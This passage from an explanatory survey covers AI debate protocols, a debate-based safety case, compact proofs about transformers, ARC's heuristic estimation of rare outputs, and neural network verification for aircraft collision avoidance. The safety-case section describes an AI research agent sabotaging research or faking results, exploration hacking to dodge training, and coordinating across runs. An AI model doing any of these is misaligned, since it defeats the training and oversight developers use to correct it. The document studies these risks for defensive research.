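If A's result is wrong, B can always win. The disputed stretch begins with a correct memory state and ends with a wrong one. B can keep it that way by choosing the first half when A's halfway state is wrong and the second half when it is right. The final step then also begins right and ends wrong, and the judge sees the mistake. If A's result is right, A can state the true memory every time, and B has no mistake to point to.

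The judge checks one step in a million, but B has to run the whole calculation to know which half to pick. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves the general version. For a calculation with *T* steps and a memory of size *S*, the debaters' time grows like *T* log *T* and the judge's like *S* log *T*. The honest side wins even if its opponent has unlimited computing power.

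Some steps may be questions for a person, such as whether a clause in a contract is ambiguous. The theorem treats human judgement as a *black box*, which anyone can query but nobody can inspect, and this is why there are two debaters. Classical results show that a single powerful system can convince a weak checker of the outcome of a very long computation, but they rely on having the computation's code and are false in general if the computation consults a black box.

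People also disagree with each other, so the main theorem allows their answers to be random. Suppose A reviews the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn. A leaves out one study as flawed and estimates that three quarters of human raters would agree that it is. If B objects, the judge asks raters that one question, and A wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to three quarters.

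Let *K* measure how sensitive the whole task is to human judgement. If the probabilities of people's answers change by at most *x*, the probability of the final result changes by at most *Kx*. Up to constant factors, the costs are:

> Debaters' time: *K*² *T* log *T*
>
> Judge's time: *K*² + *l* log *T*, where *l* is the length of a question
>
> Human judgements: *K*²

The judge accepts a correct answer with probability at least 3/5 and a wrong one with probability at most 2/5. The majority verdict across about 130 debates is 99% reliable.

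If *K* stays fixed, a million-step task needs no more human judgements than a thousand-step one, but that number can still be very large. With *K* = 1, the published protocol samples the disputed judgement about 20 million times. A protocol that needs fewer samples may exist, but *K* is a more basic limit because it can be as large as *T*, and the theorem saves human effort only if *K* grows more slowly than the square root of *T*.

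### Obfuscated arguments

In doubly-efficient debate, the debaters must write out the full argument in enough detail that a person with unlimited patience could check all of it. For a large program, that means explaining every line. The debaters would have less to write if A split its claim into a few subclaims, B picked one, and A split that one again, because nobody would have to write out the arguments for the others. But B may then know that A is wrong without knowing which subclaim is false.

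Suppose *x* is the product of two secret 300-digit primes, and A claims that *x* is prime. A divides the possible factors up to √*x* into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. B can run a quick test which shows that *x* isn't prime. But neither A nor B knows which interval contains a factor, because finding out requires factoring *x*, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that (RSA encryption depends on this). If B guesses, it has to guess right in about 300 rounds in a row, a chance of about 1 in 10³⁰⁰.

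Beth Barnes described this *obfuscated arguments problem* in 2020, after it came up in experiments with human debaters. It undermines the hope that lies are harder to defend than to refute.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) drops the requirement that the second debater find the flaw. One system, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and bets that the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. Later rounds, and finally a human judge, settle the bets.

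In the prime factor example, the estimator can give each interval a 10% chance of containing the smaller factor. The prover can't identify an interval where this estimate is badly wrong, so it gains little from its obfuscation.

The rule makes life harder for honest provers. Suppose a claim is true only if all 99 of its subclaims are true, and they are. A dishonest estimator can say that exactly one is false and that it could be any of them. This makes the whole claim false, although the estimator is off by only about 1% on each subclaim, so the prover wins very little by betting against it. The theorem therefore promises a reward to honest provers only if their arguments are *ρ-stable*:

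> If each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the overall answer is wrong with probability at most ρε.

Here ρ is 99. If the claim is that most studies of a drug found it effective, and two thirds of them did, ρ is only 4, because reversing the majority means overturning a quarter of the favourable studies.

Let *d* be the number of times the prover splits a claim. If the prover can answer every subclaim and its argument is stable, honesty earns it an expected reward of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1). And for every strategy the prover might adopt, some estimator of limited size ensures that

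> average reward ≤ P(the prover's answer is correct)/ρ^(*d*+1) + η

where η is a small number. A prover that is often wrong therefore earns less than an honest one. When the prover plays its best strategy, knowing that the estimator will respond as well as it can, its answers are wrong less than 5ε of the time.

With ρ = 4, *d* = 5 and ε = 1%, the theorem guarantees that fewer than 5% of answers are wrong, but only if stability and the prover's ability to answer each fail on at most one question in 409,600. With ten subclaims per split, the bound on the estimator's size is more than 10²² queries to the prover for each bit of the question, ignoring constants. A much smaller estimator may be enough, but the proof doesn't show how to find one, because it constructs the estimator with an algorithm that needs the true answers at every step.

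An unstable argument makes debate less useful but not less safe, because the prover loses even if it is right. Mathematical proofs are an example, since one wrong step can ruin them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving proofs to a proof checker and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

In July 2026 they corrected an error in the main theorem. The original definition of stability used conditional probabilities, and three researchers who have since become co-authors found that the proof failed. Computers can catch such errors, and the 2023 team had formalised their main theorem, with slightly different details, in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs.

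### Random checks

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a stronger guarantee for the same class of problems with a simpler protocol, which replaces the estimator with a challenger. If the challenger shows that the prover's argument is too sensitive, the prover loses. Otherwise the challenger picks a subclaim at random, favouring those that matter most to the result, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

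Suppose the prover claims that two thirds of the studies favour the drug, when in fact most don't. At least a quarter of the studies it counts as favourable must then be misdescribed, so picking one of them at random finds a false subclaim with probability at least 1/4. In general, the probability is at least 1/ρ per level, or 1/ρ^*d* for a debate with *d* levels. An honest prover never loses, so one loss is enough to refute an answer.

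With 99 subclaims per split and five levels, checking everything takes 9.5 billion human judgements. The table shows what random checks would take if the judge allowed each kind of argument:

| The claim is true if | ρ | Chance of catching a wrong answer in one debate | Debates needed to catch it with 99% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most subclaims are true, and the prover says two thirds are | About 4 | At least 1 in 1,024 | About 4,700 |
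| Most subclaims are true, and the prover says 50 of the 99 are | 50 | At least 1 in 312 million | About 1.4 billion |
| All 99 subclaims are true | 99 | At least 1 in 9.5 billion | About 44 billion |

This guarantee covers each individual question, whereas prover-estimator debate only limits the average error. The challenger's strategy also works against every prover and doesn't require knowing which subclaims are false. For simple arguments, an ordinary program could carry out the strategy, and catching wrong answers would then not depend on how well the challenger was trained.

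Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better. If human judgement is a black box, any method needs on the order of ρ^*d* judgements to find the flaw. Extending debate to more sensitive arguments therefore requires further assumptions about how people judge.

The theorem defines the correct answer to the final question as whatever the judge says, so it doesn't account for the judge's mistakes. If a judge made a random mistake in one judgement out of 1,000, an honest prover would lose about five out of 4,700 debates. The bound guarantees only about five losses for a dishonest prover too, so a judge who relied on the bound alone could hardly tell the two provers apart.

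### One prover and a fixed checker

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two equally able systems, at least one of them truthful, which may be unrealistic. They prove that one prover is enough if the task is robust, meaning that its result stays the same when a small fraction ε of the human answers are wrong. Their protocol that needs the fewest human judgements for such tasks, a number that grows like 1/ε, assumes that a cheating prover has limited computing power. Robustness is closely related to stability, so removing the second debater doesn't remove the restriction on sensitive arguments.

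No human judgement is necessary if the task has an exact mathematical definition. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues train a model to prove its answers to a fixed checking program. They tried this with a network that computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 252 and 198, the answer is 18, and a short proof is the equation 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. Any common divisor of 252 and 198 also divides the left-hand side, so none can be larger than 18. The checker only has to confirm that the equation holds and that 18 divides both numbers.

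The checker is sound for every input, so no model can make it accept a wrong answer except with small probability. Training affects only how often the model proves a correct answer. If the proof fails, the user discards the answer. This is much better than relying on a model that is right 99% of the time but gives no sign of when it is wrong.

But people have to write the checker by hand, as *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) points out. A checker for divisors is easy to write, but nobody knows how to write one for a claim like "this contract protects the hospital". Guaranteed safe AI has the same difficulty with its specifications.

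### From winning strategies to safe conduct

The debate theorems describe what happens when systems play well. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what else a developer would need to show in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Its example is an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by faking results. The AI works in an isolated data centre for about 12 hours, sends back a paper, and is then reset. The developer trains it through debate before and during this work.

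The argument needs four claims:

1. Training has brought the system close to optimal play.
2. A system that plays close to optimally gives few wrong answers.
3. The error rate stays low while the system is in use.
4. A few wrong answers cannot cause a disaster.

The theorems mainly support the second claim. Buhl and colleagues offer only weak evidence for the first. Efficient algorithms can solve games of this type when every strategy can be listed in a table, but a large neural network's possible strategies can't be. A capable system could also stop training from working by *exploration hacking*, which means avoiding strategies that would earn a high reward so that training never reinforces them. For example, a debater might never mention a kind of bug that it wants people to overlook. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to rule this out and call it a major gap. Li and colleagues expect their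 version of the game to be easier to train for, because a debater's best strategy doesn't depend on its opponent's, but their results are purely theoretical.

Even the second claim needs more than a theorem, because it depends on reliable judges. Random mistakes tend to average out over a long training run, but systematic ones don't. If reviewers always trust a result more when it comes with an elaborate statistical model, training will teach the system to supply one. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that most research on verifying model outputs either uses verification for training or assumes a checker who makes no mistakes. People also can't judge millions of training debates, so the developer would use a model of human judges and would need separate evidence that this model is reliable.

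The form of the debate also causes problems. A prover could use "significant" to mean "statistically detectable" in one subclaim and "large" in another, and a judge who sees only one branch would not notice. Some claims may also be true but hard to break into checkable pieces, such as an experienced researcher's sense that a project is promising.

Continued training supports the third claim as long as the developer updates the system often enough. The fourth depends on how many wrong actions the AI takes and how many it would need for sabotage in that setting. Suppose the AI takes 1,000 actions in a run and 1% of them are wrong. If sabotage takes 50 wrong actions, the expected 10 are too few, even if the AI chooses them to do as much damage as possible. If sabotage takes only five, the low error rate doesn't prevent it. The reset matters because an AI that could coordinate across five runs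 would have about 50 wrong actions available. Buhl and colleagues limit their argument to settings where a small number of errors can't do much harm, so it doesn't cover an AI that could cause a catastrophe with a single action.

These proofs also define honesty as giving correct answers, but correct answers can still cause harm. For example, a paper can mislead readers with true statements by leaving out failed experiments. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adds that an honest debater may still disclose information it shouldn't. Buhl and colleagues list the step from honest answers to safe actions as an open problem, and conclude that the overall argument is not strong with current techniques.

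## Proofs about one trained network

The debate theorems describe systems that play well, so a developer still has to show that training has produced one. Another approach is to prove properties of the finished network directly. Its weights define an exact mathematical function, so in principle this can be done without knowing how training went.

### What no verifier can do

Rice's theorem rules out a verifier that is both sound and complete for every program. The theorem applies to any property of what a program computes, as long as some programs have that property and others lack it. For example, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it ever recommends a lethal dose. The theorem does not apply to properties of a program's text, such as whether it has fewer than 1,000 lines, which an algorithm can easily check.

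The theorem still allows proofs about particular programs, some of which are easy to verify. For example, a program that ignores its input and always prints "ask a nurse" provably never recommends a lethal dose. Engineers who write a program and its proof together can avoid constructions they don't know how to verify.

Rice's theorem does not apply to finite checks. A language model predicts the next token in a fixed number of steps, so a computer could in principle try every prompt up to a given length. But with a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 tokens, so a practical proof has to cover many prompts at once. Such a proof can be very slow to compute even for simple networks, because the general problem is NP-hard. An agent that runs the model in a loop with unlimited memory is closer to an arbitrary program, and Rice's theorem does apply to such agents.

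Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, claims a further limit. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string *x*, written *K*(*x*), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has a very short program, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has none much shorter than itself. Let *x* encode one situation, the system's response and the policy it should follow, and let *P*(*x*) mean that the response complies. Hasan proves that a sound verifier based on a fixed formal theory can't prove "*P*(*x*) and *K*(*x*) > *n*" for any *x* once *n* is large enough.

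Suppose the verifier could prove that some specific *x* has complexity above *n* = 1,000,000. A short program could then search the theory's proofs until it finds one of a statement of this form, and output the *x* in that statement. If the program is 10,000 bits long, the complexity of that *x* is at most 10,000, which contradicts the proof that it is above 1,000,000.

Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant case above a given complexity. This doesn't follow, because the verifier may be unable to prove that a case is that complex, *K*(*x*) > *n*, rather than that it complies, *P*(*x*). Suppose a policy requires the hospital robot to brake whenever its sensor reads less than a metre. A computer can check any recorded case from the reading and the command alone, however complex the rest of the record is.

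The conclusion does hold for some policies that no computer can check directly, such as "this program never misbehaves, however long it runs". Suppose a sound verifier could certify every safe program. Anyone could then decide whether any given program is safe by running it while searching for its certificate, since they would eventually either see it misbehave or find the certificate. Rice's theorem rules out such a general procedure.

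Hasan recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each output. This is a sensible design, but it can't avoid the claimed limit, because by Hasan's definition, a case that the verifier can't certify has no proof to attach.

### Compact proofs

If a property holds for one trained network on a finite set of inputs, a proof of it always exists, but the proof may be far too long. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to shorten such proofs in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* by first working out which algorithm the network's weights implement. This kind of reverse engineering is called *mechanistic interpretability*.

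"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) trained to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each network has a single layer and 8,320 weights. The goal was to prove that a given network's accuracy over all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs is at least some bound *b*.

A transformer mixes information from its input positions in proportions called *attention*. In these networks, attention to a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number goes up by one. For the input 7, 20, 31, 30, about 77% of the attention goes to 31 and nearly all the rest to 30. The network copies the numbers in these proportions, so 31 gets the highest score.

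The simplest proof runs the network on every input. A shorter one uses the mixing. For the input 5, 20, 31, 12, the proof can check simpler inputs instead, such as 5, 5, 31, 12 and 20, 20, 31, 12. If the network is right on all of these, it must be right on the original, because the original's mixture lies between theirs. So the proof only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers. Numbers much smaller than the largest get almost no attention, so even shorter proofs assume the worst about them instead of checking each one.

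Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies in all. These are some of the results, averaged over the 151 networks:

| Proof strategy | Computing operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also assume the worst about much smaller numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without separating shared causes | 2 million | 34.9% |
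| Simplify one matrix and bound the error by a generic method | 2 million | 0.0003% |

Proving a bound about five percentage points lower takes roughly four million times less computation. But a bound of 95.3% still allows nearly 800,000 wrong answers, and the proof doesn't identify them.

The trick of "separating shared causes" depends on understanding the network. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts, which are 10 and 0 for one input and 0 and 10 for another. The total is always 10, but a proof that takes the worst case of each part separately only shows that it is at least 0. Someone who knows that both parts depend on the same number can combine their dependence on it before taking the worst case, and so recover the 10. Gross and colleagues also found that, for proofs of the same length, bounds tended to be tighter on networks that followed the simple attention rule more closely.

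The main obstacle was noise, the many small irregularities in trained weights that no simple explanation covers. A proof has to allow for the worst way these could combine. If 10,000 errors of size 0.01 have random signs, they typically add up to about 1, but in the worst case they add up to 100. When Gross and colleagues approximated four matrices separately instead of their product, the bound on the error grew by orders of magnitude and the bound on accuracy became worthless.

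In a network this small, a computer can just multiply the matrices. But a deep network passes errors through many layers, and Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation of why the errors don't build up. If they are right, better interpretability won't be enough to produce short proofs about large models.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) extended the method to other small networks, which learn operations such as addition on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. The verifier builds an idealised network from a proposed explanation and calculates the right answer's lead, meaning the gap between its score and the next highest. It then bounds how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. If the right answer leads by 5 in the idealised network, and each real score is within 2 of its idealised value, the right answer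 still leads by at least 1 in the real network. One explanation gave useful bounds for most of the trained networks. The researchers couldn't turn an earlier explanation into a short proof, because it left too much of the networks' behaviour unexplained.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a general test for explanations. A good explanation should yield a tight bound and a proof that takes little compute to check. A failed proof is harder to interpret, since the explanation may be wrong or the noise may be too great.

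### Estimates without proof

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded the work by Gross and colleagues, is trying to avoid the worst-case assumption by estimating a network's behaviour from its structure with *heuristic arguments*. These can be wrong, but they don't need to allow for every possible coincidence.

The basic idea is the *presumption of independence*, which means treating two quantities as unrelated until somebody points out a connection. Christiano, Neyman and Xu, in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), observed that heuristic arguments of this kind often give reasonable estimates, but that nobody had a formal framework for them comparable to the one for proofs.

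The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which a detector flags an output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds on one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by random sampling would take about 10¹⁸ samples, while estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million.

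If the conditions always occur together, the true probability is 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher. Without knowing how the conditions are related, the lowest upper bound anyone can prove is also 10⁻⁶. The heuristic estimate is far lower than the proved bound, but it is only reliable if nobody has missed a connection between the conditions.

In 2025, ARC organised its research around a conjecture called the *matching sampling principle*. For every network there should be an explanation, not much larger than the network itself, from which an algorithm can estimate the network's average output. In the time it takes to run the network 1/ε² times, the algorithm should achieve

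> (estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × variance of the output

This is the accuracy of random sampling. With ε = 0.01, for example, the algorithm can take as long as 10,000 runs would. The full version averages the error over many related questions, because an explanation for a single question could just contain the answer. The explanation doesn't have to be human-readable.

The algorithm must also be "mechanistic", which ARC hasn't formally defined. Roughly, it must not assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a network outputs 1 on 100 random inputs of *n* bits, and a crude analysis of its structure suggests an average of 0. Sampling would estimate the average as 1, while a mechanistic estimate would be 100/2ⁿ until somebody supplied a structural reason for the outputs. Such an estimate would be valuable for a network that behaves well only in tests, because it doesn't treat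 good test results as evidence about other situations.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal overview by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, describes the center's eventual plan. Developers would record structure as training adds it to a model, use it to estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour, and train the model until that estimate is acceptably low. They would have to record the structure during training because it could be hidden in the finished weights. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that studying its code reveals nothing useful beyond its inputs and outputs.

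### Rare outputs

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested some simpler methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. Each method estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top prediction on random prompts from one of eight distributions, such as strings of Python code that end in a colon. The true probabilities lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Wu and Hilton measured them with about 4.3 billion samples, but allowed each method only the equivalent of 65,536 runs of the model.

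One approach, *importance sampling*, makes the rare event more common in testing and then corrects the estimate to match its real frequency. If one robot trip in 10,000 passes a glass door, an engineer can send half the test trips past one and count each crash there as 1/5,000 of a crash. Another approach, *activation extrapolation*, uses the network's internal values. One version splits each internal state into two parts, assumes the parts are independent, and recombines them across samples, which turns 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

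Importance sampling and activation extrapolation both beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. But importance sampling requires finding inputs that trigger the rare output, which may be impossible if the trigger is something like a secret password. Activation extrapolation doesn't require this, so Wu and Hilton remained interested in it.

The presumption of independence causes errors here. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out that the splitting method makes the two parts uncorrelated but not necessarily independent. In their experiments, it mostly overestimated the rare probabilities. Their alternative breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones, as a one-in-a-billion event might be broken into nine successive one-in-ten steps. When overestimates and underestimates counted the same, this method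 was more accurate than splitting on the one-layer and four-layer models and about equal on the two-layer model. If underestimates count much more, as they might in a safety audit, the splitting method can be preferable because it tends to overestimate.

Parulekar and Liu also criticise Wu and Hilton for adjusting each method's estimates before scoring them, using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Parulekar and Liu's own method avoids this adjustment, but it relies on a fitted distribution of internal values and has no guarantee if the fit is poor.

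ARC's more recent work has stronger theory but studies simpler networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) covers *multilayer perceptrons*, networks in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. Its algorithm calculates how the distribution of values changes from layer to layer, without running the network on any inputs. For example, if a unit receives a normally distributed value with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and sets negative values to zero, its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.4. The algorithm also tracks how units vary together, and can add corrections where the values aren't normally distributed.

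Wu and colleagues prove that, for random networks of width *n* and fixed depth, the best version of their method reaches a given accuracy about *n* times faster than sampling does, if *n* is large and the required accuracy is high enough. In experiments with networks of width 256, the method's error was around 1,000 times smaller than sampling's when the networks had two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller when they had four. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

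They also tested their algorithm on rare outputs. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities of roughly two in a million with a typical error below 30%. Sampling with the same amount of computation would almost always give an estimate of zero.

However, these guarantees cover only untrained networks with random weights. They also bound the average error over many such networks, so a particular one can still be an exception. Training adds the kind of structure that makes a presumption of independence fail. The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) overview says that its researchers don't fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to find and use such structure, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag". 4o4-ai's *AlgZoo*, a summary of a set of small test networks that ARC released, says that the largest one ARC's researchers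 believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters.

It is also unclear which structure an explanation should include. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* argues that it would have to explain any scheming by the model, even if the scheming doesn't affect performance in training, while leaving out countless irrelevant details. In a later comment, someone who had returned to ARC claimed that it has much clearer answers to most of the objections in 2026 than it had in 2025. Those answers may be good, but the published theorems for random networks don't test them. ARC is also running a contest to improve its algorithms, with at least $100,000 in prizes, but *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* says that this too will use random networks.

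### Certified properties of language models

Full proof is still possible for larger models if much less is proved about them. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) worked with a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on the task of closing a quotation with the right mark, single or double.

Somani first looked for a small *circuit*, a set of connected components that would do the task with the rest of the network switched off. One circuit for closing quotations was right on 511 of 512 new prompts. For the similar task of closing brackets, one circuit was right on 255 of 256, and the only exact circuit Somani found used all 144 of the model's attention heads, the units that determine where the model takes information from.

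To make the model easier to verify, Somani removed a step that rescales values between layers and replaced selected attention heads with short, readable programs. Further training of the whole model restored its behaviour, but the model could still do the task with the programs switched off. Somani therefore froze everything except the parameters attached to those programs. The final circuit has three connections, and the altered model is only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

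For a fixed list of 1,280 prompts, Somani proved that the circuit always prefers the correct mark, that irrelevant text doesn't affect its choice, and that each connection is necessary for half the prompts. The fourth property is that the choice survives small changes to the circuit's final internal values. Suppose the correct mark leads by a margin *m*, and let *u* and *v* be the lists of weights that turn those values into the two marks' scores. If every value changes by at most ε, the lead can shrink by at most ε times the sum of |*uᵢ* − *vᵢ*|, so the choice is safe whenever

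> *m* > ε × Σ|*uᵢ* − *vᵢ*|

With a lead of 3 and a sum of 200, for example, ε can be anything below 0.015. Somani proved the property for ε = 0.01 on every prompt, and the whole verification took 67 seconds.

This is a proof about part of a fairly large model, but the claim is very narrow. It compares only the two quotation marks, so the model could still score some other token higher. The proof also covers only the circuit. Somani tested the complete model on the same prompts and found no errors, but didn't prove the result for the complete model. With the replaced heads switched off, the model was still correct on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts, so it has another way of doing the task that the proof doesn't describe. Somani also reports that the circuit fails on an input outside the list.

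Running the circuit on each case would have been enough to check the discrete choices on 1,280 prompts, as Somani acknowledges. Proof adds most for the internal changes, because there are infinitely many of them. But they aren't changes to a prompt's wording, and a small rewording can change the internal values by much more than 0.01.

A guarantee about output probabilities is also different from a guarantee about conduct. Suppose a hospital uses a language model to answer patients' questions about medicines:

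| Statement | What a proof needs |
|---|---|
| On this prompt, the probability that the next token is "yes" is below one in a million | One run of the model, with an allowance for rounding |
| The same holds for every prompt in a given set | A run for each prompt, or bounds that cover many prompts at once |
| The probability that a reply recommends an overdose is below one in a million | A definition of such replies and a bound on their total probability |
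| The model's advice never harms a patient | All of the above, and a model of what patients do with the advice |

Somani's proof and the estimates by Wu and Hilton cover only single tokens, but a model that is unlikely to answer "yes" can still answer "of course" or "take two more". A bound on the probability that the model advises an overdose has to cover every possible wording, and the probability of each complete reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. If the model can also order medicines, a proof has to cover the effects of its orders too.

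Patients who use the model over the internet also need to know that it is the one in the proof. *Sable* (2026) describes a cryptographic method for this. The operator publishes a commitment, a kind of digital seal that fixes the weights *W* without revealing them. It then attaches a proof to each answer *y* that

> *y* = *F*(*W*, *x*, *r*)

where *F* is the model's computation, *x* is the prompt and *r* is a random seed that the operator didn't choose. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. If somebody had proved that the model with weights *W* never recommends an overdose, this would extend the guarantee to answers received over the internet, provided that the commitment is to those same weights. Without such a theorem, a patient could receive dangerous advice along with a valid proof that it came from the right model.

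## Checking single decisions of an aircraft collision-avoidance policy

Verification has gone further for networks that have only a few inputs, as many machine controllers do. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid another aircraft, the "intruder". Its designers worked out the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a lookup table of over 2 gigabytes. That may be too much for certified aircraft hardware, so engineers explored replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that need less than 3 megabytes in total. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved some of the first detailed properties of these networks.

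Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the intruder, the direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five advisories, and the policy issues the one with the lowest score. Four advisories are turns to the left or right, either weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second). The fifth, "clear of conflict", means that the aircraft doesn't need to turn. The previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude determine which of the 45 networks is used.

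A network has 300 hidden units in six layers, and about 13,000 parameters. Each hidden unit is a *rectified linear unit*, or ReLU, which adds up its weighted inputs and replaces a negative total with zero:

> relu(*z*) = max(0, *z*)

A property in this setting consists of a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs. In one example, the inputs are all situations where the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, and both are moving at 960 feet per second or more. The condition is that "clear of conflict" never gets the lowest score. Proving this property is single-decision verification, like the proof that the hospital robot never chooses forward when it senses an obstacle.

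### Search by constraint solver

To prove such a property, Reluplex searches for a counterexample, an input in the set whose output breaks the condition. If a complete search finds none, the property holds.

The search would be easy without the ReLUs. All the other steps in the network are weighted sums, and the standard simplex method can quickly decide whether a set of linear constraints has a solution. A ReLU passes its total through unchanged if the total is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Once we fix which of these two cases applies to every ReLU, the whole network is linear, but 300 ReLUs have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

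Reluplex avoids most of these combinations by delaying the choice between cases. It temporarily lets a ReLU's output be inconsistent with its input, and corrects these inconsistencies one at a time as it searches for a solution. It splits the problem into the two cases only after correcting the same ReLU five times. Each split narrows the possible values of other units, which often determines their cases too. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to determine all the rest. For the head-on property, Reluplex needed about 52,000 splits across 42 networks.

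They tested ten properties, including these:

| Property | Networks | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed value | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| In the same situation, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| If the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, "clear of conflict" is never the best option | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
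| If the intruder is far enough away, "clear of conflict" is the best option | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| If the gap in altitude is large, the network never advises a strong turn | 1 | No answer | |
| If the gap in altitude is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the next is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False | 11 hours |

The two properties were false for different reasons. In the last row, the counterexample was an input for which the network disagreed with the lookup table, so the engineers planned to retrain the network. In the second row, the specification was wrong. It didn't allow for the networks' tendency to repeat their previous advisory even when the intruder is far away, which Katz and colleagues decided was acceptable.

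On eight simpler questions with a limit of four hours each, Reluplex answered all eight, while the best general-purpose solver of the time answered three. These results are now mainly of historical interest, because later tools are much faster.

### Bounds and splitting

Most of the faster tools start by calculating limits on what the network can output, instead of searching for a counterexample. A very small network shows how this works. Let *x* be any number from −1 to 1, and let

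> *y* = relu(*x*) + relu(−*x*)

Suppose the requirement is that *y* is at most 1.5. The simplest method, *interval bound propagation*, calculates a range for each unit from the ranges of its inputs. Both *x* and −*x* lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU outputs between 0 and 1, and *y* is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the requirement, because it allows both ReLUs to output 1 together, which would require *x* to be both 1 and −1.

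Splitting the range at *x* = 0 solves the problem. If *x* is between 0 and 1, the second ReLU outputs 0 and the first at most 1, so *y* is at most 1. If *x* is between −1 and 0, the first ReLU outputs 0 and the second at most 1, so *y* is again at most 1. The two halves cover every *x*, so the requirement holds. Computer scientists call this method *branch and bound*. It calculates a bound and, if the bound is too loose, splits the inputs (or a ReLU's two cases) and tries again on each part.

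A better bound can make the split unnecessary. *Linear bound propagation* limits each ReLU by a straight line instead of a single number. When *z* is between −1 and 1, relu(*z*) is never above (*z* + 1)/2. Applying this to both ReLUs gives

> *y* ≤ (*x* + 1)/2 + (−*x* + 1)/2 = 1

The two *x* terms cancel because the method tracks that both ReLUs depend on the same input. Gross and colleagues gained accuracy similarly by separating shared causes in their small transformers. In deeper networks, the errors from the straight lines build up, so tools still have to split.

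The same ideas give a general rule. Let *X* be the set of inputs, *Y* the set of unsafe outputs, and *R*(*X*) the calculated range, which contains every output the network can produce from *X* and possibly others. Then:

> If *R*(*X*) and *Y* have nothing in common, the policy is safe on all of *X*.

In the example, *Y* is everything above 1.5. The first range, 0 to 2, overlaps *Y*, so it is inconclusive. The ranges after the split, 0 to 1, do not overlap *Y*.

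For the opposite case, *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) defines the policy as violating the property if and only if *R*(*X*) lies entirely inside *Y*. That would mean that every input in *X* leads to an unsafe output, which is a much stronger claim than that some input does. If the unsafe outputs were those above 0.9, the range 0 to 1 wouldn't lie inside *Y*, but *x* = 1 would still be unsafe. So the absence of a violation in this sense doesn't prove that the policy is safe.

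### Why splitting can take forever

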